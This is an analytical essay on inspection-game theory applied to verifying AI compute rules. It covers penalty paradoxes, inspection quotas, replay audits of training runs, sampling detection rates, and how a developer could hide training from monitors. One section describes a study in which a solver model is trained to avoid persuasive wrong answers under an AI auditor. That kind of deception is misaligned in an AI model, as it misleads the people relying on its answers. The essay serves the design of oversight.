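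O'Neill explains the same result by how cautious the regulator is. He calls a system "sluggish" if it needs a lot of evidence to signal guilt but is highly credible when it does, and "hair-trigger" if it signals guilt easily. His example of a sluggish improvement is a treaty that lets inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever a seismic network reports a nuclear explosion. Drilling would eliminate almost all false alarms, but the network would still miss some tests. Such a system works best for a cautious user, so a regulator that adopts one becomes more cautious to take advantage of it. In the second example, the regulator's rate of false accusations falls from 23.8% to 10.3%, while its hit rate falls by only half a percentage point.

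He adds that the regulator prefers the improved indicator despite the extra cheating, because the regulator's expected payoff rises from 0.133 to 0.154. These figures appear to repeat the sign error in his first table. Setting the regulator's payoff to 0.1 for undisturbed compliance, 0 for an accusation and +1 for an unanswered violation reproduces them exactly. If an unanswered violation is worth −1 instead, the regulator's expected payoff is 0 under both indicators.

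Among 1,000 developers, the improved indicator reduces false accusations from 208 to 88, but unanswered violations rise from 67 to 77 and 18 fewer developers comply. At this regulator's values, the losses cancel the gain. This is because a regulator in case C is willing to respond to clean results and prefers to respond to alarms, so its payoff is the same as if it responded to everything. If every accusation is worth the same to the regulator, right or wrong, no improvement can raise its payoff until the monitor is good enough to move the regulator out of case C.

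Improving a very weak monitor can also increase cheating under the payoffs of the main example. Suppose the false alarm rate is again 10%. A monitor with a 10% hit rate carries no information, so the regulator responds to a third of developers at random, and half of all developers cheat. At a 30% hit rate, the regulator relies mainly on alarms, and 56% cheat. Cheating falls only once the hit rate passes about 30% and the regulator stops responding to clean results.

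Case C is disturbing when the response is severe, because it means punishing developers whose results are clean. Koppl objects to a similar implication in criminal law. The philosopher Larry Laudan had proposed convicting repeat offenders on "clear and convincing" evidence, which he put at about a 70% probability of guilt. Koppl points out that a jury that learned of the defendant's record and started from a prior above 70% could convict on evidence that favoured innocence. He also warns that the rule would give police more reason to blame past offenders for unsolved crimes, and so affect who came to trial. Case C is much less objectionable when the response is mild, as when a tax office audits a few returns with nothing suspicious in them.

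### A floor under the crime rate

Heavier penalties may also fail to deter cheating once better monitoring stops having much effect. *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence* (Friedman and Wickelgren, 2006) models crime with jurors who reason by Bayes' rule from imperfect evidence. Some crime remains in this model even with no limit on punishment, because convictions become hard to obtain when crime is very rare.

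The formula for case A gives the size of this floor for a two-result test. Suppose jurors consider convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so k is 9 and they convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%. If the evidence incriminates 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent, the floor is at odds of 9 × 0.01/0.9, or 1 to 10, which is a crime rate of about 9%.

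At that rate, 91 of every 1,000 people are guilty. The evidence incriminates 82 of them and 9 innocent people, so 90% of those it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough to convict. If only 50 people were guilty, it would incriminate 45 of them and 9 or 10 innocent people, and the share would fall to 83%. The jurors would then acquit everyone, no penalty would deter anyone because nobody would receive it, and crime would rise again.

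Koppl's figures for individual verdicts fit this result. He calculates that a jury with a 90% standard of proof needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 if its prior is 50%, 36 if it is 20% and 81 if it is 10%. Evidence with a ratio of 90, as in the example, can therefore support a conviction only if the prior is at least about 9%.

A heavier penalty does reduce cheating while the regulator is still in case B. At a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a third of the developers in O'Neill's model cheat. If the penalty for a violation that draws a response doubled, cheating would fall to 20%, and the regulator would act on 71% of alarms. If the penalty were ten times as heavy, cheating would still be 20%, because the regulator would act on only 19% of alarms, which would offset the stronger deterrent. This 20% floor may rise if heavier penalties make the regulator more reluctant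 to punish the innocent, since that would increase k.

Friedman and Wickelgren identify two ways to lower the floor, one of which is better evidence. If the evidence in the example incriminated 0.1% of the innocent instead of 1%, the floor would drop from about 9% to about 1%.

The other is to require stronger evidence before a case can go to trial. This can make convictions possible at lower crime rates, even though it sounds lenient. Jurors should start from the share of guilty people among those on trial, which may be much higher than the share in the population. Suppose prosecutors use a screen that flags 60% of guilty people and 10% of innocent ones, and bring only those cases. With a crime rate of 1.6%, about 10 guilty people and 98 innocent ones out of every 1,000 would go to trial. The jurors' prior would be 9% again, so the same courtroom evidence would be just strong enough to convict.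 The screen therefore lowers the minimum crime rate at which jurors can convict from 9% to 1.6%.

This works only if the prosecutors' evidence gives jurors information that the courtroom evidence does not. If both came from the same faulty sensor, knowing that a case had passed the screen would add nothing. The screen also lets more of the guilty escape, since at most 54% would be convicted instead of 90%. Friedman and Wickelgren's unlimited punishments can make up for that, but if the law limits a regulator's fines, the screen might weaken deterrence more than it helps.

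The floor also depends on how strong the strongest evidence can be. A two-result test gives every alarm the same likelihood ratio, so once cheating is too rare for that ratio to justify a response, no alarm can justify one. The square-root monitor has no such limit because it gives graded scores, and the rarest are almost conclusive. With the payoffs of the main example, making the penalty ten times as heavy would reduce cheating under that monitor from 42% to 14%, and making it a hundred times as heavy would reduce cheating to 2%. The regulator would respond to fewer and fewer violations, and only when the evidence was overwhelming. Real evidence usually has a limit, since a broken sensor or a forged record can imitate even the most damning result. How far heavier penalties can reduce cheating then depends on how often that happens.

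In *Modelling crime response to deterrence*, Nurhan and Short (2026) study a related model in which a judge sets one threshold of guilt for the whole society and a legislator sets the punishment. A judge who could keep that threshold fixed as crime fell would not face the same floor, because the floor comes from jurors reconsidering whether each conviction is worthwhile.

### What the regulator has to know

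To tell which case it is in, a regulator needs four quantities: the hit rate, the false alarm rate, its cost ratio for the response it is considering, and the share of developers who would still cheat if every alarm led to that response. Because deterrence affects that share, last year's cheating rate is a usable estimate only if the monitor, the penalties and the regulator's habits have stayed the same.

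The limits below are for case B and the monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. They are calculated as if each response were the only one available.

| Response | Cost ratio | Respond to only some alarms if cheating would be below | Respond to some clean results too if cheating would be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for an explanation | 0.05 | 0.3% | 19% |
| Response for which both mistakes are equally bad | 1 | 6% | 83% |
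| Halting the cluster | 4 | 20% | 95% |

If 10% of developers would cheat, the regulator should send a letter after every alarm but should not halt every cluster that sets one off. So deterrence can be strong enough to change when the regulator should use a severe response without changing when it should use a mild one.

With the current monitor, the regulator should halt clusters after every alarm only if more than 20% of developers are willing to cheat. Upgrading the monitor to a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2% would lower that threshold to 8%. But the upgrade would also deter some developers. The regulator should act on every alarm if 10% were still willing to cheat, but not if only 5% were.

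The share of developers who would cheat is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on private gains, but a rough bound is sometimes enough. If committed violators alone put the prior odds above k × f/h, the regulator should act on every alarm, however well deterrence works on other developers. With the improved indicator and k = 1, this happens when committed violators make up more than about 12% of developers. If nearly all developers would comply without monitoring, the prior odds may stay below k × f/h even when all the rest cheat, and the regulator should then ignore every alarm. O'Neill's assumptions rule out this outcome because all his developers gain from an unanswered violation.

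Weissenberger found that if the inspecting side sets its cut-off exactly where a deterrable partner starts to comply, a small estimation error can cause a very large loss, because the partner switches from compliance to cheating all at once. He therefore regarded some excess deterrence as natural. But his inspecting side keeps to its cut-off. A regulator that decides after each alarm whether to act cannot give itself the same margin, because extra deterrence would make its alarms too weak as evidence to act on.

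Past investigations offer a more direct check. Suppose the response threshold is 50%. If investigations confirm three quarters of alarms, the regulator has good reason to keep acting on every alarm. If they confirm about half, the regulator is close to case A. If they confirm far fewer, the regulator is probably still using a prior from before developers adjusted to the monitor. Investigations that miss well-hidden violations will make alarms look less reliable than they are, and the regulator should allow for this before it becomes more lenient. It also needs enough cases. If investigators confirmed 10 out of 20 alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so a regulator with a 50% threshold still couldn't tell whether to act on the next one.

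## How often to inspect, and what penalties change

In O'Neill's model, the regulator gets evidence for free and only decides how to respond to it. That fits a power meter that runs all the time better than it fits an audit of a training run, because repeating even part of a run takes chips and skilled staff. A regulator that pays for each audit must first decide how often to audit.

### The costly-inspection game

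Suppose an inspection never raises a false alarm, so whatever it finds is a real violation, and the regulator always penalises it. The hit rate h is now the probability that an inspection finds a violation that exists. The outcome also depends on four stakes:

- g, the developer's gain from a violation that goes undetected
- S, the penalty if the regulator catches it
- c, the cost of one inspection to the regulator
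- B, the value to the regulator of catching a violation instead of missing it

In the table below, the regulator's payoffs are relative to not inspecting in the same circumstances.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer: g or, with probability h, −S. Regulator: hB − c | Developer: g. Regulator: 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer: 0. Regulator: −c | Developer: 0. Regulator: 0 |

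If the regulator inspects a share i of developers, it catches a violation with probability i × h. A violation is then worth g − i × h × (g + S) to the developer on average, and compliance is worth 0. The developer is indifferent when

inspection rate = g / (h × (g + S))

If a share v of developers violate, an inspection finds something with probability v × h and is worth v × h × B on average. That equals its cost when

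violation rate = c / (h × B)

As with the bus company's ticket checks, each side's stakes determine what the other side does. Only the hit rate appears in both formulas.

With g = 1, S = 4, c = 1 and B = 10, a group of 1,000 developers would look like this:

| | h = 50%, S = 4 | h = 80%, S = 4 | h = 50%, S = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 400 | 250 | 200 |
| Violations | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| Violations caught | 40 | 25 | 20 |
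| Violations missed | 160 | 100 | 180 |
| Probability of a violation after an inspection finds nothing | 11% | 3% | 11% |

Raising an inspection's chance of finding a violation from 50% to 80% cuts the share of developers inspected from 40% to 25%, and the share who cheat from 20% to 12.5%. A violator's risk of getting caught stays at 20%, the level at which a gain of 1 balances a penalty of 4, but better inspections reach that level with fewer visits. Violations fall because an inspection with a 50% chance of finding a violation justifies its cost to the regulator only if at least one developer in five is cheating, while one with an 80% chance does so if one in eight is.

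The better inspections also catch fewer violators, 25 instead of 40, so an agency that measured its success by the number caught would seem to be doing worse.

This drop in inspections is the paradox Wittman described, in which inspectors use a better technology less often. He analysed agreements between states that cannot verify each other's compliance perfectly and have no third party to enforce the terms. He asked when such agreements are desirable and what sustains them, both when states move simultaneously and when they move in sequence. Without an outside enforcer, the penalty S is whatever the inspecting state can inflict by itself, for instance by leaving the agreement, so negotiators cannot raise S simply by writing a larger penalty into the text.

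In the costly-inspection game, the paradox applies only to technology that is already fairly good. With the stakes above and a hit rate below 10%, inspecting is never worthwhile, so the regulator never inspects and everyone violates. Between 10% and 20%, inspecting is worthwhile, so the regulator inspects everyone, but even certain inspection deters no one. The regulator inspects less as the technology improves only when the hit rate is above 20%.

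### The paradox of penalties

Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 at a hit rate of 50% halves inspections and leaves violations at 20%. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved that a higher penalty has this effect in a general game between police and motorists, which includes the costly-inspection game as a special case. Police patrols depend on whether people speed, but the economic theory of crime had treated the chance of meeting the police as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain, that a driver weighs against the fine. Tsebelis called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint.

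He expected a heavier penalty to reduce violations only temporarily. With S = 9 and 40% of developers still facing inspection, a violation is worth −1 on average, so violations drop. Inspectors then find little, and the agency moves its staff to other work. Once inspections fall below 20%, violating becomes worthwhile again, and the process settles only when violations return to the level that justifies an inspection.

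Rewarding compliance has the same result. Tsebelis showed that welfare programmes that make honest life more attractive leave the crime rate unchanged in equilibrium and reduce enforcement. By the same logic, faster permits for compliant AI developers would reduce audits but not violations.

The heavier penalty does not even benefit the regulator. Per 1,000 developers, the regulator carries out 200 fewer inspections, which cost 1 each, but catches 20 fewer violations, and each catch is worth 10, so the two amounts cancel. With a higher hit rate, it carries out 150 fewer inspections and catches 15 fewer violations, which also cancel, but developers commit 75 fewer violations.

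The paradox depends on several assumptions, and the weakest is that the value of a catch, B, does not depend on the penalty, S. The bus company keeps its fines, so a larger fine makes each catch worth more. If it doubled the fine from $60 to $120, it would need to check only one passenger in forty, and a check would pay for itself if one passenger in sixty rode free instead of one in thirty. Fare-dodging would therefore halve. An AI regulator probably cares more about stopping a dangerous training run than about collecting money, so its B would not rise with the fine. If it disliked imposing harsh penalties, B would fall as S rose, and violations would increase.

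Another assumption is that the price of an inspection stays constant however many the regulator buys. Suppose instead that inspectors are scarce and the price of an additional inspection is proportional to the inspection rate, reaching 1 when the rate is 40%. Raising S from 4 to 9 still halves the inspection rate, but it also halves the price of an additional inspection, so violations fall from 20% to 10%.

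A heavier penalty makes the most difference when the inspection budget is fixed. If the regulator can inspect 30% of developers and must spend the whole budget, raising the penalty S from 4 to 9 cuts violations from 100% to zero. If it may return unspent money, the same increase cuts violations to 20%. Penalties therefore matter most when a regulator cannot afford as many inspections as it would like.

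The paradox still holds when developers differ, as long as the regulator is indifferent about inspecting, because the share of violators must then be c/(hB). Differences matter if some developers would violate even when inspection is certain. With h = 50% and S = 4, certain inspection deters only developers whose gain is below 4. If 30% have larger gains, the regulator inspects everyone and 30% violate. Raising S to 9 deters more developers, but once the share of violators falls to 20%, the regulator starts to cut inspections and violations fall no further.

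In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) split Tsebelis's payoffs into their components, filled them in from empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. Researchers also disagree about whether people who learn by trial and error would reach the equilibrium. Tsebelis argued that they would, even if they only copied whatever had worked best so far. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses the same evolutionary approach to argue that the paradox disappears when the population is finite.

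Commitment removes the paradox more directly. A regulator that could bind itself to inspect 41% of developers would deter everyone at S = 4, and a heavier penalty would let it do so with fewer inspections. In the ordinary game, making catches more valuable to inspectors reduces violations, since B is in the denominator. But Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found that higher rewards for inspectors can increase crime when the inspector moves first.

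The 20% violation rate depends on the chosen stakes. If catching a violation were worth 1,000 times the cost of an inspection, which is plausible for a training run that could cause a disaster, the equilibrium violation rate at h = 50% would be 0.2%. That lower rate is consistent with *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification games, which notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The paradox would still hold, but there would be few violations left for a heavier penalty to prevent.

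### A limited number of inspections

Treaties often limit the number of inspections. In the early 1960s, talks on a nuclear test ban stalled because the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. O'Neill recounts that concern over the value of each inspection led the game theorists Melvin Dresher, Harold Kuhn and Michael Maschler to study how best to use a quota. The dilemma was that an inspection used on one suspicious event is no longer available to deter a later violation.

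von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, sets out Dresher's game and generalises it. The regulator has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the developer can count the inspector's visits. In the simplest case there are two quarters and one inspection, and the developer will violate at most once. An undetected violation gains the developer 1, and a caught one costs it 1. An inspection catches any violation in the same quarter.

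If the regulator always inspected in the first quarter, the developer would violate safely in the second, and if it always saved the inspection, the developer would violate at once, gaining 1 in either case. If the regulator instead inspects in the first quarter with probability p, the developer's expected gain is 1 − 2p from violating immediately and p from waiting, because the second quarter is safe only if the regulator has already used its inspection. The two are equal at p = 1/3, which limits the developer's expected gain to 1/3.

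A regulator with one inspection to use over four quarters should inspect with a probability of 20% in each of the first three and 40% in the last. The probability is higher in the last quarter because there is no later period to protect. If detection ended the game but carried no further penalty, all four quarters would be equally likely to be inspected.

Using an inspection in a quarter when the developer complies weakens later deterrence. Suppose the regulator has two inspections for four quarters. If it inspects in the first quarter and finds nothing, it has one inspection for the remaining three, from which the developer can expect to gain 0.50. If it waits and the developer complies, the regulator still has two inspections, and the developer can expect to gain only 0.14. Dresher's game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, so the wasted inspection leaves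 the regulator 0.36 worse off even if it costs no money.

But catching a violation turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1. The regulator should therefore inspect in the first quarter only if the odds of a violation are above 0.36/2, or a probability of 15%. In equilibrium, the developer violates in that quarter with this probability. Under a quota, using an inspection thus lowers the payoff the regulator can expect later. This loss takes the place of c in the costly-inspection game, and it changes with the time and the inspections left.

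Von Stengel's formula also gives a rough idea of what was at stake when the superpowers argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. If the year is divided into twelve monthly periods and the penalty for a caught violation equals the gain from a successful one, a would-be violator can expect 55% of the full gain with three inspections and 10% with seven. The calculation ignores seismic evidence, which would have helped inspectors decide when to look, but it suggests that the difference was large enough to justify the dispute.

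A regulator that did not inspect in a given period usually does not know whether a violation took place. Von Stengel proved that it can choose the best inspection probabilities without knowing this, because they depend only on how many periods and inspections are left, regardless of how many violations the developer intends or how many have already succeeded. This holds even if later violations are worth more than earlier ones, as when a series of thefts of nuclear material finally yields enough for a bomb. A hidden training run carried out in instalments would have the same structure, since the last instalment produces the finished model. The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to what the developer would have gained from it.

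*Inspection games in arms control*, by Avenhaus and colleagues, places this work in a first phase of research, from about 1961 to 1968, when researchers gave little attention to measurement errors. Later models added other choices. In *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty*, the inspected party also decides how much to cheat at a single production site. More cheating brings a larger gain but is easier for inspectors to find.

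Zero-sum payoffs treat a caught violation as a victory for the regulator. Maschler assumed, more realistically, that both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation. The regulator prefers compliance because a caught violation means that inspections failed to deter. With these payoffs, the paradox of penalties returns in a milder form. If a caught violation is half as bad for the regulator as a missed one in the two-quarter example, the developer violates in the first quarter with a probability of 67%, whatever the penalty. Quadrupling the penalty halves the chance that the regulator inspects in that quarter, from 33% to 17%. The regulator is then more likely to still have its inspection available in the second quarter, so the overall chance of a violation falls from 78% to 72%.

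### An AI solver and an AI auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to the training of language models. A model called the solver answers questions, and training may have taught it to give a persuasive wrong answer rather than "I don't know." Another model, the auditor, chooses whether to check the answer. The auditor gains reward for catching a bad answer, loses some for every audit, and loses more if the audited answer turns out to be fine.

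In the basic model, an audit always reveals whether the answer was bad. The equilibrium is:

audit rate = temptation / (reward for a good answer − reward for a caught bad answer)

bad-answer rate = (audit cost + extra cost) / (reward for a catch + extra cost)

If an audit costs 1, a catch earns 10 and auditing a good answer carries no extra cost, 10% of answers are bad, as in the costly-inspection game with a perfect hit rate. An extra cost of 2 would raise this to 25%, because the auditor would need to expect more bad answers before an audit was worthwhile. The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate, so it doesn't change the share of bad answers. If the temptation is 1, widening the gap between the solver's two rewards from 5 to 10 halves the audit rate from 20% to 10%.

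Agarwal and colleagues point out that models trained in small steps will not generally settle at this equilibrium. They see this as an opportunity, because rewards that keep changing as the two models learn might hold them near the outcome people want most, in which the solver gives good answers and the auditor rarely has to check.

To try this, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model for programming, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote Python code or abstained. The auditor read the code and either wrote a test meant to make it fail or abstained. Separate tests determined whether the code was correct. After each of 80 rounds, a program chose one of eight reward schemes, favouring those that had led to good results but still trying the others. It scored a correct answer at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false accusation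 at −0.3 and a missed error at −1.

The share of all problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes and when the researchers trained the solver alone. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, the share was 57%, compared with 84% under the simpler fixed scheme. But the solver achieved much of this by abstaining more often. On that benchmark, it also solved fewer problems than under the simpler scheme and had a lower total score than the original model.

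These results provide little evidence about whether heavier penalties reduce auditing, because the main comparison was between whole reward schemes and did not vary the penalty alone. Each scheme also had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The solver often writes wrong code by mistake, but a company that hides a training run does so knowingly. A company can also anticipate that a regulator will relax after a few quiet years, while the solver adjusts only after training has rewarded or penalised it. Agarwal and colleagues could reset both models' rewards after every round, but no regulator controls what a company gains by cheating, and changing fines or an agency's budget may take years.

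The auditor's situation is closer to that of a real agency. If a government funds inspectors according to the violations they find, their work will look unnecessary when compliance is good, even if their inspections are the reason for it.

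## What compute monitoring and training-run audits can detect

To apply these models to AI, a regulator needs a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each of its methods. By late 2026, researchers had measured these rates for a few methods in laboratory tests or simulations. The rates for most other methods were only engineers' estimates or assumptions.

Baker and colleagues split verification into four questions. For computing that a developer declares, the questions are whether it produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and whether those models and outputs have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared computing, the questions are whether any capacity in known data centres is unaccounted for, and whether the developer has hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands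 of AI chips for months, so their scheme doesn't cover small experiments.

An audit of a training run can establish which model a developer trained, but checking the model's properties takes separate tests. Suppose a rule requires developers to measure how much a new model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce the danger before release. The regulator must still run the weapons test on the audited model, and that test can also miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

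### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose answering these questions with six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance alone if states built it fully. The last column of the table describes the public evidence as of late 2026.

| Layer | What it observes | What raises an alarm | Evidence on error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Traces of the work each chip does | Missing traces, or traces that don't fit the declared work | No measured rates |
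| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic the declared work would not produce | Laboratory tests of the replay step only |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of work, such as power use | More activity than the declared work explains | Simulations and small tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | A report of a violation | No measured rates |
| Interviews of personnel | What employees tell inspectors | Inconsistent answers | No measured rates |
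| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Signs of undeclared work or sites | No measured rates |

Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but their chance of detecting a violation depends on how many people know about it, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. A violator will also tend to target the weakest layer. If a developer refuses an inspection, a regulator can presume that it is hiding a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation.

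### Recording and replaying a training run

Naci Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a training-run audit by recording and replay, meant for rival states. It works as follows:

1. Taps on the network cables copy the data entering and leaving the developer's machines.
2. The taps compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of data and send only the fingerprints to the regulator. The developer keeps the data.
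3. The developer declares which work each stretch of fingerprints belongs to.
4. The regulator picks some stretches at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The developer loads this data into a sealed facility, which recomputes the fingerprints. If they differ from the ones the regulator holds, the developer has supplied different data.
6. The facility repeats the declared work and compares its result with the recorded one.
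7. It tells the regulator only what both sides agreed in advance to disclose, such as whether the results matched.

The fingerprints commit the developer to a record before it knows which parts the regulator will check. The developer can't rewrite the record later, because changed data would almost certainly have a different fingerprint. The regulator never sees the developer's models or its customers' data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* adds a device to block ways of sending information past the taps, because later checks of the recorded data couldn't reveal them.

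An auditor can check part of a training run by repeating a few steps, if the developer has committed to the model's state at the start of those steps and to the batches of training data that follow. The auditor should get nearly the same result. Repeating the whole run from scratch would not work as an audit because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs of the same procedure that start from different random values end with different and equally valid models.

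A match is also limited evidence. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) studies reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and replays the simulated environment in which a model acted. A successful replay shows that the environment would produce the recorded events again, but not how the model was trained. Repeating the training steps shows more, but only about work that left a record.

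### How much to sample

Auditing a training run by repeating it requires chips. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model trained so that an outsider can replay every operation. Its audit program replays each processor's work in turn. Auditing a run this way would take a single processor 82 years if the run had used 1,000 processors for 30 days. Ten processors would need 30 days to audit a 1% sample.

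Suppose the regulator divides the run into segments and checks each one with probability s. It misses a given violating segment with probability 1 − s. If n segments contain violations, it misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^n, so

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If 100 of 10,000 segments hide undeclared work and the regulator checks 1% of all segments, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of catching at least one.

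| Violating segments | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the probability of detection reaches 95% when n is about 3/s. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a large hidden training run than a brief one. The amount of honest work around the run affects the cost of the audit but not the probability of detection.

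The formula holds only if checking a violating segment always exposes it. If the comparison exposes only half of them, the effective value of s halves, and detection in the example drops from 63% to 39%. The developer must also commit to its records before it learns which segments the regulator has picked. If the developer does the hidden work on chips outside the monitored cluster, n is zero and sampling cannot detect it.

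The same arithmetic applies to whistleblowers. If each of 200 people who know about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely if the developer picks them for their loyalty.

Cankaya's draft assumes that a developer who commits a violation wants to keep it secret. Such a developer has to evade every check, because the regulator needs to catch it only once. But a single mismatch is enough only if mismatches reliably indicate violations.

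### Why honest work can fail a replay

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

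AI chips perform huge numbers of additions in parallel. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) traces mismatches between different chips' results to details that chip makers leave unspecified, including rounding rules and the order of addition inside the units that multiply matrices. An auditor whose chips handle these details differently will get results slightly different from those an honest developer recorded.

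Each training step starts from the numbers the previous step produced, so differences between the original run and its recomputation accumulate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured this by recomputing stretches of different lengths. Longer stretches ended with larger errors, although all stayed well within the method's tolerance. If each step added one unit of error and the auditor tolerated 50, an honest stretch of 40 steps would pass, but one of 100 would raise a false alarm.

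The auditor can restart from a recorded state more often, which keeps the stretches short but requires more fingerprints and slows training. It can also tolerate larger differences, but then it may accept records that a developer has altered slightly. Choosing the tolerance is the same problem as choosing a point on O'Neill's identification curve.

Other false alarms do not come from arithmetic. In an early version of the system in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, the fingerprint covered a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs that did the same thing had different fingerprints. *A system overview* mentions memory errors caused by cosmic rays and evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case. The system it describes is expected to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one false mismatch per million checks would give the regulator false alarms to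 investigate every day.

A failed check doesn't show whether a mismatch came from a malfunction or a deliberate violation. Cankaya's draft points out that if regulators routinely attribute mismatches to malfunctions, a violator can expect the same excuse to work, which weakens deterrence. If they treat every fault as a deliberate violation, false accusations will destroy the agreement. He therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms before relying on it, and to agree on an investigation procedure that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice.

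### Whether training can be made reproducible

One remedy is to make every computation deterministic, so that the same inputs give exactly the same output. An auditor could then treat any difference as a mismatch, with no tolerance. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether this is practical for training.

*OVIG* (2026) calls exact replay difficult to deploy in optimised training environments. It proposes comparing gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model at each step) instead, and allowing for the differences that honest work produces on different hardware. Critics of exact replay also stress that many things have to stay fixed at once, and that a mathematics library, the communication between chips, the data pipeline, custom code or a software update can each break it. Defenders reply that finished models usually give repeatable results already, and that developers have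 their own reasons to want stable, repeatable training. Critics largely concede the point about finished models but maintain that training is harder because every step depends on the state left by the one before.

Two systems show that exact replay of training is possible at a modest scale. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested it on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It reproduced all 2,100 evaluated steps bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Deterministic training took about 9% to 13% longer than ordinary training and gave almost the same accuracy. *OPEN-1B* applied exact replay to training a model from scratch. With two machines, communicating in a fixed order took 13% longer than the usual method, and computing the fingerprints cut training speed by about 9%.

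These results show that at least some training can be made deterministic, but they don't settle whether a developer could keep thousands of chips deterministic for months while its engineers continually change the software. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to require a monitoring system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Slowing all training by 9% to 13% would by itself use up that allowance, and it would affect honest developers as well as violators.

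*ReplayAudit* also provides one of the few measured false alarm rates, zero in 15,000 checks of clean records. If the checks were independent, the true rate is probably below 0.02%, since a higher rate would usually have produced at least one false alarm. The evidence that the system catches violations is weaker. It rejected all the violations its makers simulated, but one test included only four forgeries, and a system that catches half of all forgeries would catch all four one time in sixteen. The makers also designed the forgeries, and a determined developer might design better ones.

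### Spare capacity in known data centres

A developer could truthfully declare some of its work and use the data centre's remaining capacity for undeclared work. In Baker and colleagues' sensor layer, trusted computers first confirm that the declared work is real, and power meters or other sensors then estimate whether it accounts for everything the chips did.

Kimpson and colleagues' detection rates come from simulated power data in which no one tried to evade detection. Unexplained power use could come from cheating, but also from inefficient software or a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a declared workload should draw as an open research problem. Without a good prediction, the regulator can't know how large an excess is suspicious.

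Network taps can also cover the same gap, since hidden work is of little use if its results can't leave the building. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Traffic inside the cluster is much heavier, and he expects that taps there would need to be introduced in phases. These are engineering estimates of cost and don't include error rates.

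The regulator could also limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires chips to share large updates constantly, while a finished model mostly sends out text. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, is one terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from the use of finished models. Training methods that exchange less data would be slowed less, so the slowdown may change as those methods improve.

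Such a limit makes a violation harder without improving the evidence, as rough seas do in O'Neill's example, so alarms from other sensors may be less convincing.

Compute totals may also be too coarse to check some rules. Cankaya argues in a draft that knowing the number of operations, or the split between training and use, is little help in determining whether a developer uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every piece of work. Totals would be more useful for checking a rule that only caps the size of training runs.

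### Counting chips and searching for hidden sites

None of these methods works on a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about. Regulators can look for such sites by tracking chips from the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that caps the size of training runs and verifies the cap by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. If inspectors can't find a chip that the records show as sold, they have reason to suspect a hidden site.

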